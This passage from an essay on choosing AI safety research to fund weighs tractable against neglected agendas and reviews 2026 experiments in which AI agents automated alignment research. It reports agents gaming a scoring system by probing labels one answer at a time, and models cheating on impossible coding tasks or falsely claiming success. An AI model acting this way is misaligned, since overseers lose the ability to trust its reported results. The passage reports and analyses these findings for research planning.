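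The argument therefore applies to some tractable agendas much more than others. Companies already sell AI agents without having solved multi-agent safety, so progress there is unlikely to bring a release forward. The criticism applies better to safeguards against bioweapons, because a company may hold back a model that could help someone make such a weapon. After reading the essay, one commenter cared slightly less about protecting against such threats, which would be a mistake if the danger came from a developer that wouldn't have waited for safeguards. Tests can even serve Wei Dai's purpose, since a model that fails a good test makes a problem easier for leaders to see.

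Funding illegible problems also has risks. One commenter suspected that researchers have neglected many of these problems for good reason, and worried that the essay would draw scarce talent away from urgent work. Another pointed out that outsiders can't tell who is making progress on an illegible problem and who is wasting time. Funders already struggle to judge theoretical proposals, so even if they accepted the argument, they would find it hard to act on.

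### Looking where the light is good

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024), who favours theoretical approaches to alignment, makes the related complaint that most safety researchers choose easy problems over those that might decide whether humanity survives. Wentworth compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

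One explanation is selection. In Wentworth's example, Alice spends a few months on how to make a model report what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate between models and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 30% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After three years, about one would still be working on hard problems and about 26 on easy ones, even if nobody had changed their mind about which mattered more.

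Wentworth also thinks that when newcomers notice the hard part of a problem and see no way to begin, they return to an easier version and then justify it as a useful step. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who may see how to start on the hard part.

The selection model shows that a field would drift towards easy problems whether or not they were valuable, so an agenda's popularity is weak evidence of its worth. The model can't show that easy work is useless, and Wentworth accepts that easy problems may sometimes be the right ones. Wentworth assumes in the essay that most researchers are looking in the wrong place, and refers readers to earlier essays for the evidence. One later reviewer objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable work.

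The better defence of feasible work is that it can make hard problems easier to approach. Wei Dai attributes one version to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind learning from human feedback. In this version, aligning systems that people can't easily supervise may first require knowledge and skills gained from aligning today's models. Wei Dai would ask whether there are less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter argued that the best time to work on a danger is just before AI becomes capable enough to cause it, because researchers can then demonstrate the problem in a model and test their solutions.

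The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports both sides. They were easy to study and became popular, as the selection model predicts, but poor results then led Google DeepMind's team to move away from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on agent foundations, a kind of theoretical research that can't be criticized as chosen for being easy to study, but in 11 years it got much less feedback on whether its approach was working.

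Researchers may get the least feedback on the problems where they need it most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, which 19th-century physicists thought carried light waves until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. A company can't safely rely on such a correction with a superhuman AI, because it may discover that the system is misaligned only after deploying it. For now, researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people. Tractable work is therefore a good way to make progress on hard problems that already appear in a mild form, such as flattery, but it is less clear that it would help with problems that arise only in far more capable systems.

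### Results that would have come anyway

Even useful work may be a poor choice for a philanthropist if a company would soon have done it, because the funding only makes the result available sooner. Suppose two projects cost the same, and either result would do the same amount of good each year for ten years. Funding a project whose result companies would reach a year later gains one year of that good, while funding one whose result nobody else would reach gains all ten.

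| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 15% |
| If the grant is not made | Companies get the same result a year later | Nobody gets the result |
| Extra years of use if the project succeeds | 1 | 10 |
| Expected extra years of use | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Project B is worth nearly twice as much as Project A, but a funder who ranked the projects by tractability would choose Project A because it is more than five times as likely to succeed.

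Small changes can reverse the order again. A becomes slightly better than B if companies would take two years to catch up instead of one, if there is a 10% chance that they would never catch up, or if new technology will make both results obsolete after five years. AI methods can age quickly, so a funder shouldn't assume that an unusual result will stay useful for a decade.

It is hard to know what companies would have done without outside help, but data filtering is an unusually clear case. Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, so companies would probably have learned the basic result anyway. The tests of hostile training, which only *Deep Ignorance* ran, probably had much more counterfactual value. Multi-agent safety does well on both measures, since experts consider tests of multi-agent systems tractable and companies have been slow to work on them.

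A funder can also look for problems that companies ignore now but will care about later. If the research is ready when companies recognise the problem, they can use it at once. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay attributes this approach, in their own words, to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Redwood's work on control fits this description, since it began about two years before all three leading companies had taken up the subject. That gap probably understates Redwood's contribution, because its results may have prompted the companies' interest.

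### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Some safety results may come from making models more capable, without any safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting ordinary capability progress as safety progress.

They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture the most variation between models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

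Scores on tests of moral knowledge and truthfulness tracked capability closely, with correlations above 0.8 for two of the best-known benchmarks, ETHICS and TruthfulQA. Resistance to jailbreaks did not track capability closely, and more capable models were more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful in making weapons. The result could also depend on the measure used. The Brier score, which partly reflects how often a model is right, had a correlation with capability above 0.9, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only about 0.2.

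A funder could use this method to rule out projects that would only raise benchmark scores that would rise without them. But a correlation across models can't show what a particular training method does. A safety technique may still improve scores on a benchmark that generally tracks capability.

Later work supports the distinction. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, which tests whether models state things they know to be false when pressured. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Much stronger models still have similar problems, so research on honesty is still needed. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

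### Research by AI systems

Another kind of progress in AI capability could make some safety grants redundant, because AI systems may do the research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers AI development as a whole, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

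Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

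Two experiments in 2026 tested AI agents on alignment research directly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a small-scale version of the problem of supervising an AI that is smarter than its supervisor. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score).

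If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 70%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring system, so some of their gains may have come from fitting the test. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

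The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. On the coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems. (This is not the Chen who led Anthropic's filtering experiment.) Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. An automatic check rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

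The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the least progress on flattery and the most on exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that researchers can use training to improve safety scores without waiting for more capable models. The automatic check measured only losses of ability, so some methods could also have made the models more capable, though 30 minutes of training is unlikely to have added much.

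The agents also beat the ideas of 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method but, unlike the agents, could not test and improve it. The agents' result for each failure was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures the researchers worked on, none of their ideas scored above zero while preserving general ability. The lack of testing could easily explain this, since a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of several benchmarks.

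The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours, though the agents also needed computing power to train the models.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. By the test's measure, its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that measure, which covered only the ten chosen failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper, adds that the team didn't test whether any of the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

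### Work that is easy to check

Both experiments used problems whose solutions could be scored. Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research on such problems is already practical, and that the main bottleneck is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They hope agents will take over well-specified problems so that people can work on vaguer, riskier ones.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why the vaguer problems may be much harder to automate. Experts can agree on whether a proof is correct or a program runs, but they find it much harder to judge whether the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a superhuman one. Their judgement may also be wrong in consistent ways. If developers train agents to win people's approval on such questions, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

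Combining results is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is not scheming, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and there may be too many papers for people to check.

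AI may still develop research judgement, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Chen and colleagues also found that giving agents a human researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results. But people could score the outcomes of these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues count dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that people can't reliably check, so a funder shouldn't expect an AI to settle which agendas deserve more money.

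If the price of easily checked research keeps falling, paying people to do it by hand will become a poor use of a grant. The research could still be worth funding, because a dollar may buy far more of it than before, at least until AI agents have found the easy improvements. Grants might then pay for computing power and for people who build tests, since agents need a benchmark for a failure before they can work on it. The agents' records would also be useful. Chen and colleagues logged 1,601 methods, including failed ones, which are missing from published estimates of how often alignment research succeeds.

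Cheaper research doesn't change who benefits from the results. An AI company with thousands of agents would still have little commercial reason to assign them to multi-agent safety, because its rivals would share the gains. Progress could also be slow on failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days, because each experiment would take days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, even with automated researchers working on both.
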